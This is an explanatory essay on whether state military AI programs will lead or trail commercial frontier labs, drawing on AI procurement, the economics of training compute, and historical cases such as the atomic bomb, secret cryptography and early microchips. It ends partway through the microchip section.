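# Will state military AI programs lead or trail commercial frontier labs?

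## What it means for a military to lead or trail in AI

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies, for tasks ranging from sorting satellite images and planning strikes to answering office email. Governments directed the development of earlier technologies of similar strategic importance, but private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems of 2026, and armed forces buy access to them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines how a government might run a single national effort to build advanced AI, treats this as a break with the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. It also allows that Washington may seek much tighter control as officials come to understand what AI means for national security. It is unsettled whether that will happen, and whether a military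 program could then overtake the companies. The answer affects whose safety rules govern the strongest systems, who has more bargaining power when an army negotiates with a supplier, and how hard companies and states race each other.

### Frontier models and what they take to build

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Frontier labs are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which are random before training. During training, computers give the model a fragment of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of words. Further rounds of training reward the model for following instructions, writing working code or reasoning through long problems.

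Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, largely determines the model's cost. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year. Models are trained on specialized chips in data centers. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia processors that drove the AI boom of 2023. The biggest sites are nearing a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use. A site of that size takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates its upfront cost at about $38 billion.

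Researchers are the other large expense. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that computing hardware made up 47–64% of the full development cost of several models, research staff 29–49% (including their company shares) and energy only 2–6%. The models are old now and the proportions may have shifted, but they show why a government cannot close the gap by buying chips alone.

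The headline cost of a training run also leaves out most of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and only about $500 million of it on the final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. A defense ministry with the budget for only one giant run therefore could not build a frontier model, because it could not pay for the experiments that show what to run. Following should be cheaper than leading, since a follower can copy what worked and needs fewer experiments. Denain and Wu checked this against two smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its research computing budget on final runs, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, which supports the idea. Z.ai spent 12.3%, which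 hardly supports it, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### What holding the weights allows

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without help from the company that trained it. A military with the weights could run the model on a classified network, a government network that officials have cleared for secret information and where they must approve each piece of software. It could also train the model further on secret data, train it to stop refusing certain requests, and keep using it after the contract ended.

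A customer without a model's weights sends requests to machines the supplier controls, so the supplier can update, limit or switch off the model. A license can also place a copy in a secure government cloud while the company still owns it. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the US military as mostly renting its AI, with little capacity to control or oversee the models it relies on. In June 2026 President Trump tried to remove the worst of that risk without taking possession of the models. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable a system troops depend on, or materially alter it without the government's approval.

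A model's weights do not come with the training data, the failed experiments or the people who would build its successor. A military that took only the weights would match the lab that day and fall behind at the lab's next release.

Anyone can download, run and adapt the weights of an open-weight model. The best of these models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, by the measure in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A military with enough chips therefore need not trail what the public can buy by much more than that, even if the frontier labs object to its plans. This holds only as long as companies keep publishing their weights.

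### Building first and using early

People who ask whether a military is "ahead" in AI usually conflate who builds the most capable model first with how soon the military can use a model of that quality, whoever built it. A military that is far behind in building models can still use comparable ones almost as soon as anyone else.

The second is measured by the access lag, the time between a model's public release and its availability to military users on their own networks. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set a target of 30 days and made the ability to meet it a primary criterion for buying models. Access has been slower in practice. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026). It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker 2026).

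The date a military gets a model can also overstate its position, because the same quality of model is less useful in a locked-down setting. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and says they get as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but the reasons are specific. GenAI.mil did not let the official connect other software to the model, build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or give the model access to an inbox. Chatham House, the London policy institute, makes a similar distinction between three AI races: to the frontier, to diffusion through the economy, and to application. A military that trains no models of its own can still do well at spreading AI through its ranks and finding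 uses for it.

The lag can even be negative. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Mythos, only to selected partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts reports from early June that the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence arm, was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, a military agency had a model that ordinary customers could not buy, without having to train it.

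### From customer to owner

There are several arrangements between renting a model and owning the laboratory. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, count a project as state-led only if the government both decides when development starts and stops and acquires the finished model, so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit. By that test, the first two rows below are ordinary commerce and the other five are state-led. The rows run roughly from least to most state control.

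| Arrangement | Who decides when training starts and stops | Who has the finished model | Who decides how the military uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Company | Company | Both, through the contract |
| Customer with a specially adapted model | Company | Company, sometimes with a copy on government networks | Both, through the contract |
| Single contractor building to order | Government; the company does the work | Government; the contractor may keep a copy | Government |
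| Government-led consortium | Government, across two or more labs | Government; members may keep copies | Government |
| Legal compulsion | Government, by legal order; the company does the work | Government; the company may keep a copy | Government |
| Nationalization | Company at first, government after the transfer | Government | Government |
| Government lab | Government throughout | Government | Government |

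Google's "Gemini for Government" belongs in the second row. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes it as a specialized version of Gemini for military staff. A contractor in the third row might win a competitive tender or be a partner that helps design and pay for the system. A consortium needs two or more labs, whether state-owned or privately owned.

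Compulsion and contracting can be hard to tell apart. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can make a company put its government contracts ahead of other work. Anderson-Samways and Delaney class that case as contracting if the company signed willingly, and as compulsion only if the state forced it to accept the contract. Nationalization transfers a private lab, or its project and weights, to the government. It might take in the whole company, one team, or only the half-trained model. A government lab does the work from start to finish, and the state either owns most of it or supplies most of its managers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory therefore counts, although a private partner runs it for the Department of Energy.

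In that last case, the project would be state-led but not necessarily military. A civilian department could run it, and the forecasters and policy experts whom Anderson-Samways and Delaney assembled thought that slightly more likely than control by the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

A project can also become state-led gradually. The White House might receive daily reports on a company's training run and have the power to halt it, while the company keeps the model. Or a law might make companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model but give officials no say in the training. Neither arrangement alone makes a project state-led, but the two together could, without the state seizing a company or building a new laboratory. The Cairo Review's essay predicts that the United States will move in this direction, which it calls soft nationalization, through reporting duties, early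 access and a say over releases, while the labs stay in private hands. Control of chips is another route. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that if the government monopolized the computing power that frontier training needs, it could in effect ban rival projects without taking over any company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers outright nationalization far less likely, citing its cost, the legal challenges it would face and the state's lack of recent practice.

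Official US policy defaults to the first row of the table. In its June memorandum, the White House told agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but allowed them to customize it further or build their own where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product.

As long as the military is a customer, its conflict with AI suppliers is over the terms of use. A usage restriction is a supplier's contractual or technical limit on what its model may do for the buyer. An "any lawful use" clause removes such limits and lets the military use the product for anything the law permits. The January strategy required that clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic insisted on two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon named it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers government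 systems, which can bar the supplier from defense work.

### Spin-off and spin-on

Dual-use technology can serve both military and civilian purposes. Spin-off is when civilians adopt technology developed for defense. Chatham House traces Silicon Valley, semiconductors, the internet and GPS to Cold War defense contracts. Spin-on is when armed forces adopt technology that companies developed for other customers.

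Toh and Mullins trace the shift to spin-on back to the end of the 1970s, when a government that had dictated to industry in the Second World War began to outsource more of its technology and to shed its own capacity to make weapons and manage purchases. By the Clinton years, spin-on was doctrine. DVIDS's *All Benefit From DoD-Industrial Dual-Use Partnerships* reported that Jacques Gansler, a senior Pentagon official, held that superiority on future battlefields depended on the Defense Department's ability to use commercial advances.

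Frontier AI is an unusually large case of spin-on, the military adoption of commercial technology. A military that relies on commercial models trails by definition in building them. Whether it also trails in using them depends on procurement and security approval, which it partly controls.

### Where things stand, and what secrecy hides

In December 2026 the strongest models on the market come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading labs hold stronger ones that they have not released. No government is known to have trained a model that matches them. The US military runs commercial models on both unclassified and classified systems. GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

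That account relies on public information, which is incomplete. The January strategy has a classified annex, and the June memorandum called for another classified annex within 90 days. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were preparing safety measures in secret. Companies also rarely disclose how they divide their computing power.

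A secret military program to match the frontier from scratch would need so many chips, so much electricity and so many researchers that suppliers and competitors would probably notice. Public data cannot rule one out, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and there is no full public account of the rest. Taking a commercial or open-weight model and training it further on classified data would be much easier to hide. Any hidden military lead is therefore more likely to be in a particular use, such as code-breaking or targeting, than in general capability.

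The evidence has to be indirect. It includes the history of who led on the atomic bomb, cryptography, microchips and space launch, and why. It also includes things that can be counted, such as money, chips and staff, and the systems that American, Chinese and other forces can be seen running. Contracts and court rulings show who sets the terms, and safety rules show which limits companies and governments each accept. Theorists have also modeled how races between rivals unfold.

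Forecasters have tried to quantify the outcome, starting from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that yields a first estimate. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked their forecasters about AIR-10, an AI system that speeds up leading AI research teams tenfold. In principle, one could test for AIR-10 by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which was which. A lab or an agency could pass this test without outsiders knowing.

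## Two technologies that governments led: the atomic bomb and cryptography

Governments have secretly held technical leads before. The best-documented cases are the atomic bomb and cryptography, the science of codes, and they needed very different resources. The American bomb project employed about 129,000 people at its peak, while three British mathematicians with almost no equipment discovered the public-key methods that later protected internet traffic.

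### Building the bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Physicists soon saw that each split might release neutrons that would split more atoms, in a chain reaction that could power a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which made its first grant to physicists, of $6,000, in early 1940.

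British work gave the project its urgency. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The true figure was tens of kilograms, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. A British government committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, used its report to win Roosevelt's backing that October. The Army took over in the summer of 1942 because the next step was building factories. In September it put in charge Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Less than three years later, on July 16, 1945, his teams tested a bomb in New Mexico.

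Groves ran the project, but few of its workers were in the military. The Army's official history, Vincent Jones's *Manhattan* (1985), lists 84,500 construction workers, 40,500 plant operators and 1,800 military personnel in June 1944. Universities did most of the physics. Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. The Army had wanted the Los Alamos scientists to join the military but dropped the idea after several objected.

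Private companies did most of the remaining work. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and behaves the same way chemically as the rest, so the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to sort atoms by a tiny difference in weight. Union Carbide ran one of those plants and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, ran another. DuPont designed, built and ran the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium, the other possible bomb material. DuPont's executives did not want the job. Senators had attacked the company in the 1930s for profiting from the First World War, so it took a fee of one dollar above its costs and gave up any patents.

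DuPont's engineers also saved the reactor from a problem the physicists had missed. The Chicago group had designed it with 1,500 fuel channels, and DuPont added about 500 more as a margin. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it shut down on its own within hours, because splitting uranium produces a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. Loading the spare channels overcame the effect, and without them the Army would have had to rebuild the reactor.

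*Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project through the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion, with 63% spent on Oak Ridge, 21% on Hanford and 4% on Los Alamos. Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison for the Congressional Research Service gives the total as $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or a little over $30 billion now. That is less than the roughly $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a single gigawatt data center, but the project took a much larger share of the economy. Stine put its peak year at 0.4% of national output, which would be more than $120 billion a year today.

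### Why no company competed

The atomic bomb easily meets Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition of a state-led project, because the government decided when work started and stopped and owned the plants and the product. Contractors still did most of the work to government order. The government led because it was the only customer and paid for everything, and it hired the skills it lacked.

American companies had nuclear physicists. Westinghouse built a particle accelerator near Pittsburgh in 1937 and used it for research on fission. But bombs had no commercial market, and nuclear power stations were too distant a prospect to justify factories on this scale. The government also controlled the inputs. In September 1942 it bought about 1,200 tons of rich Congolese ore that a Belgian mining company had stored on Staten Island, and it gave the project priority for scarce materials. Because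 copper was short, the Treasury lent more than 14,000 tons of silver for the magnets at Oak Ridge.

After the war, Congress wrote the government's monopoly into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government sole ownership of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government. Congress allowed privately owned reactors in 1954 and private ownership of fissile material in 1964. No company has ever rivaled the government in nuclear weapons, though contractors such as General Electric, which took over the Hanford plant, kept running the facilities.

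The American lead over other governments lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, though the CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the plutonium bomb's design to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet team copied it closely. But the Soviets also had capable physicists and a government willing to fund the work, and David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved them only a year or two.

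Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that kept companies out, which weakens the analogy behind proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI. Companies already sell frontier models to the public and own most of the equipment. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because few firms can make them, but suppliers sell them by the million. To reproduce the wartime arrangement, a government would have to take models and equipment from companies, whereas Groves started with almost no existing industry to take over.

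### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies sent couriers to deliver the keys. In the late 1960s James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, was looking for a way to avoid that expense. He found a clue in a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories on protecting phone calls. It described a system in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it from what arrives, so an eavesdropper hears only noise and the caller needs no secret. By January 1970 Ellis had shown that a numerical version was possible in principle, but he could not find a practical one.

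Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist who had just joined GCHQ, found one in November 1973. His method is close to RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman worked out independently at MIT in 1977. The recipient picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with another number, e. The recipient keeps secret a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1) × (q − 1). To send a message m, anyone can compute mᵉ, divide by n and send the remainder, c. The recipient then computes cᵈ and divides by n, and the remainder is m.

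If p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 are valid exponents. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who wants d needs to factor n into p and q, which is trivial for 33 but very hard if each prime has hundreds of digits.

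Early in 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Each person raises an agreed number to a private power, divides by an agreed prime, and sends the other the remainder. Each then does the same to the remainder they receive, using the same private power and prime, and both end up with the same number. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the method in November 1976, together with the general idea of public keys. GCHQ had made little use of its discoveries, partly because the computers of the time did the arithmetic too slowly. It kept them secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

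The other discovery, differential cryptanalysis, is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker has a cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen bits, and compares the outputs. An ideal cipher would make every output difference about equally likely. In real ciphers, some differences turn up too often, and which ones do depends on the key, so with enough pairs the attacker can work out parts of the key.

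Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977, resisted it unusually well. Breaking the full cipher took about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, too many for the attack to be practical. Small changes to the cipher's internal tables made DES far weaker. Critics had suspected for years that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted a weakness in those tables. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in IBM's research journal that the designers had known of differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and built the tables to withstand it. They kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed a powerful technique. Steven Levy reports in *Crypto* (2001) that the NSA already knew the method when IBM found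 it.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published openly | Lead | Secret disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970, GCHQ | November 1976 | Nearly 7 years | 1997 |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973, GCHQ | April 1977 | About 3½ years | 1997 |
| Key agreement over an open line | Early 1974, GCHQ | November 1976 | Nearly 3 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, IBM and the NSA | 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |

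The secrecy lasted much longer than the leads. GCHQ hid for more than two decades that it had been first, but outsiders caught up within seven years, and after that its secret gave it no technical advantage. The exception is differential cryptanalysis, where the state shared its secret with a company. The table is also biased toward short leads because it can include only discoveries that outsiders have since made or insiders have revealed, so any lead an agency still holds in secret would be missing.

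### How the lead wore down

The NSA first tried to slow open research. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research could break arms export laws. Hellman presented his group's papers anyway. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, wanted to patent, but withdrew the order after protests. By 1981 the agency had settled for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publication. By then cryptography was an academic field with its own conferences, and it had researchers in many countries whom no American agency could order to stop.

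Commercial demand weakened the monopoly more. Banks needed encryption for payments, and by the mid-1990s web browsers needed it for shopping. The White House responded in April 1993 by announcing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed in secret. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in.

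For this to work, each call had to carry a block of data identifying the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the system. The receiving chip checked the block with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could find a fake block that passed in an average of no more than 65,536 tries. The two callers could then use the chip's strong encryption without the government being able to read the call. Hardly any private customers bought Clipper phones, foreign buyers had no reason to want phones that American police could tap, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

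The NSA declassified its Skipjack cipher in 1998, which let outsiders assess the agency's skill. By 1999 Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had published an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling, leaving the full version unbroken by a margin of one round. By then the government had stopped trying to choose ciphers in private. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency, held an open international contest to replace DES, and in 2000 it picked a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In 2003 the NSA approved that cipher for top-secret information. American intelligence agencies now protect their own secrets with foreign academics' work, a clear case of spin-on.

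Governments kept some of their lead in cryptography. In 2012, security companies discovered Flame, a spying program, on computers in the Middle East. Its makers had disguised it as genuine Microsoft software by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an old method for fingerprinting files. The cryptographer Marc Stevens, who had helped publish similar attacks, found that they had used their own variant. The *Washington Post* attributed Flame to the United States and Israel. If that is right, government cryptographers were still doing original work, though academics had published the main idea years before.

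### The discoveries of late 2026

AI companies now do cryptographic research too. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography produced with unreleased Claude models (Otto 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key in a lattice cipher is a poor description of the grid, and anyone without a better one would need an enormous amount of computing to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. Cryptographers developed these systems to replace RSA and its relatives, which a large quantum computer could break. The US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra repeating structure, which keeps the keys small.

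The main result is a quantum attack that exploits this structure. A group of independent cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack matters mostly because of how it scales. If designers enlarged each structured block of the lattice, the difficulty of breaking it would rise much more slowly than previously believed. The US standards avoid this by keeping the block size at 256 and adding more blocks to gain security. Against the smallest versions in use, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still out of practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether it will ever become practical. The other three papers strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

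NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards, and Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported the same view from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The order of events matters more for comparing states with companies. Anthropic sent drafts to the government and to outside cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before it published, so the agencies were among the first to read its results.

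Other discoveries that week remain secret. On December 2 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that weaken some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The same day the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant methods. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers, but would not name the algorithms. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

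On December 5 the companies identified themselves in a joint statement on Anthropic's website. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and they did not make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses.

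The central question in Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) is whether the NSA had known all along, which he concedes only people with access to classified information can answer. He reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target may be 256-bit elliptic curves, a relative of Williamson's method that secures much of the web. He also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken, in the loose sense in which cryptographers use the word. The NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list for classified systems in 2015, citing the coming threat from quantum computers. That decision is weak evidence of a hidden lead, because the quantum threat was reason enough to drop the curve.

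The agency may have acted in haste in December because the weakness surprised it, or because it had known of the weakness for years and worried that others were about to find it. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was new suggests surprise, though an ally does not necessarily hear everything the NSA knows. If past cases are a guide, outsiders could wait decades to find out.

The government then moved to restrict the research. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report of December 6 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI work on cryptography, and that new rules could require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. The proposals would also limit how commercial customers can use AI to find weaknesses in codes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Soghoian describes the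 pause as a shutdown that the NSA imposed. If so, the agency has restricted these companies more than it managed to restrict professors in the 1970s.

### Could a government hide a frontier model?

The cryptographic cases suggest that a state can hide its work for decades if the work needs few people and little visible equipment. The atomic bomb suggests that larger projects are harder to hide. Groves kept the purpose of his factories from the American public for three years, with the help of wartime censorship, but Soviet spies already had the British feasibility report by the autumn of 1941. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

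Training a frontier model is much more like running Oak Ridge than like Cocks's discovery, which he worked out in his head in one evening at home. Commercial satellites can photograph a gigawatt site, and the NSA could not keep even a much smaller data center secret. James Bamford described its Utah data center, which draws about 65 megawatts, in *Wired* in March 2012, before it opened. A government could spread the work over many ordinary-looking buildings, but suppliers and competitors would still see the chip orders and the hiring. It might be able to hide what it was training, but it would be less likely to hide that the program existed.

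Parts of AI development resemble cryptography. A better training method can be a few lines of mathematics, and a small team could keep it secret for years. But proving that it works at scale takes a lot of computing power, so even a program built on secret ideas would be hard to keep small. Using a company's model in secret is easier, but that can also leak, as the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese networks did within months.

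In cryptography, the old advantage of small, secret teams has shrunk. Two companies found serious weaknesses using models that need data centers to train, and the agencies that once led the field learned of the weaknesses from the companies, or at least had to act on their findings. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, concedes in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to". An agency can still have better mathematicians on a given problem, but it can no longer assume that nobody outside can search as widely.

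The state's power to keep others quiet may also have grown. In 1977 the NSA faced scattered academics who had tenure and wanted to publish, but in 2026 a handful of companies hold the models that can make these discoveries, and they sell to the government and need its goodwill. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the labs and the White House issued coordinated statements and that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation "essential". A few firms are easier to restrain than a whole profession, as long as nobody else has an equally strong model. The companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. If foreign or open-weight models reach the same level within a year or two, the NSA could have less time to use this secret than GCHQ had with public keys.

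## Two technologies where companies overtook the state: microchips and space launch

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold. By 1979 military and aerospace customers accounted for about a tenth of semiconductor sales, and the Pentagon was starting its own chip program because manufacturers no longer built their best products for it. Rockets took a similar path a generation later. Government agencies directed American space launch for half a century, until SpaceX, which NASA had helped finance, came to fly far more often than all its American rivals combined. Both technologies had paying customers outside government, which the bomb lacked and cryptography gained late.

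### Paying for the first chips

A transistor is an electronic switch, and the machines of the 1950s used thousands of them, wired together. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts the transistors and their connections on a single piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. The armed forces badly wanted something like this because equipment often failed at the joints between parts and missiles had to be light.

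Companies invented the integrated circuit, however, so the state only ever led in using it. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history written at the RAND Corporation, describes how each military service backed a different way to shrink electronics. The Army spent $26 million on small modules, the Navy worked on thin films, and the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", which would eliminate separate components. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit in September 1958 without government money, though his company had military buyers in mind. The next year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent for a version that factories could mass-produce.

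The first integrated circuits, or chips, were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. According to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*, their small size and low power use outweighed those drawbacks for hardly anyone except military and space customers. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, left chips out of its new System/360 computers. In 1962, NASA and the Air Force chose chips for the computer that would guide Apollo to the Moon and for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Apollo's computer needed 200,000 chips and was their largest user through 1965, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*.

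These orders made chips cheaper for everyone. Early in production, most chips on a silicon wafer do not work, and manufacturers learn to raise the share that do by making more. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, Slomovic reports, each doubling of total output cut the price per bit by 32%. At that rate, ten doublings would cut it by about 98%. The average price of an integrated circuit fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, according to the economist John Tilton, whose 1971 study of the industry is the source of many of Slomovic's figures. The government also paid suppliers as work progressed and encouraged them to license designs to a second manufacturer, which spread the know-how.

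Lower prices brought in civilian buyers. The start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped the first computer with integrated circuits in 1964, and IBM followed in 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Government purchases rose from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, but total sales rose faster, from $4 million to $312 million. The table gives Slomovic's figures for integrated circuits and for the wider semiconductor market, which includes single transistors.

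| Year | Government share of US integrated circuit sales | Military and aerospace share of US semiconductor sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | — | 50% |
| 1962 | 100% | — |
| 1965 | 72% | 36% |
| 1968 | 37% | 35% |
| 1972 | — | About 25% |
| 1979 | — | 10% |
| Mid-1980s | — | 7% |

The semiconductor column leaves out chips that IBM and other large companies made for their own machines, so it overstates the military's share of the industry's total output. By 1995 the Defense Department made up less than 5% of the US market for computers and semiconductors, according to *Second to None* (1995), the Clinton administration's strategy for using commercial technology in defense.

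Research spending shifted in the same direction over a longer period. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021) estimates that US defense research made up 36% of global research and development spending in 1960 and 3.1% in 2019. Federal research spending more than doubled after inflation, but American companies increased theirs more than fifteenfold and other countries' spending also grew fast. The federal share of US research spending peaked at 67% in 1964 and had fallen to 21% by 2019, while the business share had reached 71%. A small part of the drop in defense's share comes from a narrower definition of research that the government adopted for 2017 onward.

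### The Pentagon tries to catch up

By the late 1970s the armed forces had become difficult customers for chipmakers. They needed chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, they wanted to keep buying the same model for the whole life of a weapon, and the size of their orders was hard to predict. Manufacturers preferred to make memory chips and microprocessors for the much larger civilian market. Some defense contractors grew so frustrated that they built their own chip plants.

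The Pentagon responded by starting the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program in 1979. It signed the first contracts in 1980, and the next year it hired six companies, including IBM, Texas Instruments and Honeywell, to develop a first generation of chips. Intel refused to take part in the program. The first generation was meant to be five times better than the best chips then in laboratories, and the second twenty times better than the first.

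The General Accounting Office, which audits programs for Congress, found that the expected cost had risen from $339 million to $781 million and could pass $1 billion (GAO 1985). Only about half of the 29 planned types of chip existed by December 1984, most of them in small quantities. One of the six contractors had demonstrated a working subsystem on time, and three were expected to be about 18 months late. The first estimates were that fewer than 2% of the chips would work and that each would cost about $5,000. The Pentagon wanted to subsidize the contractors' factories to bring the cost down to $500 by 1987, but it projected that the cost would fall to $1,500 without the subsidies.

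Meanwhile, more than a dozen companies outside the VHSIC program were spending their own money on similar chips. GAO advised the Pentagon against a further $62.2 million in subsidies to encourage weapons designers to use VHSIC parts. The Pentagon disagreed, and Congress increased the program's funding.

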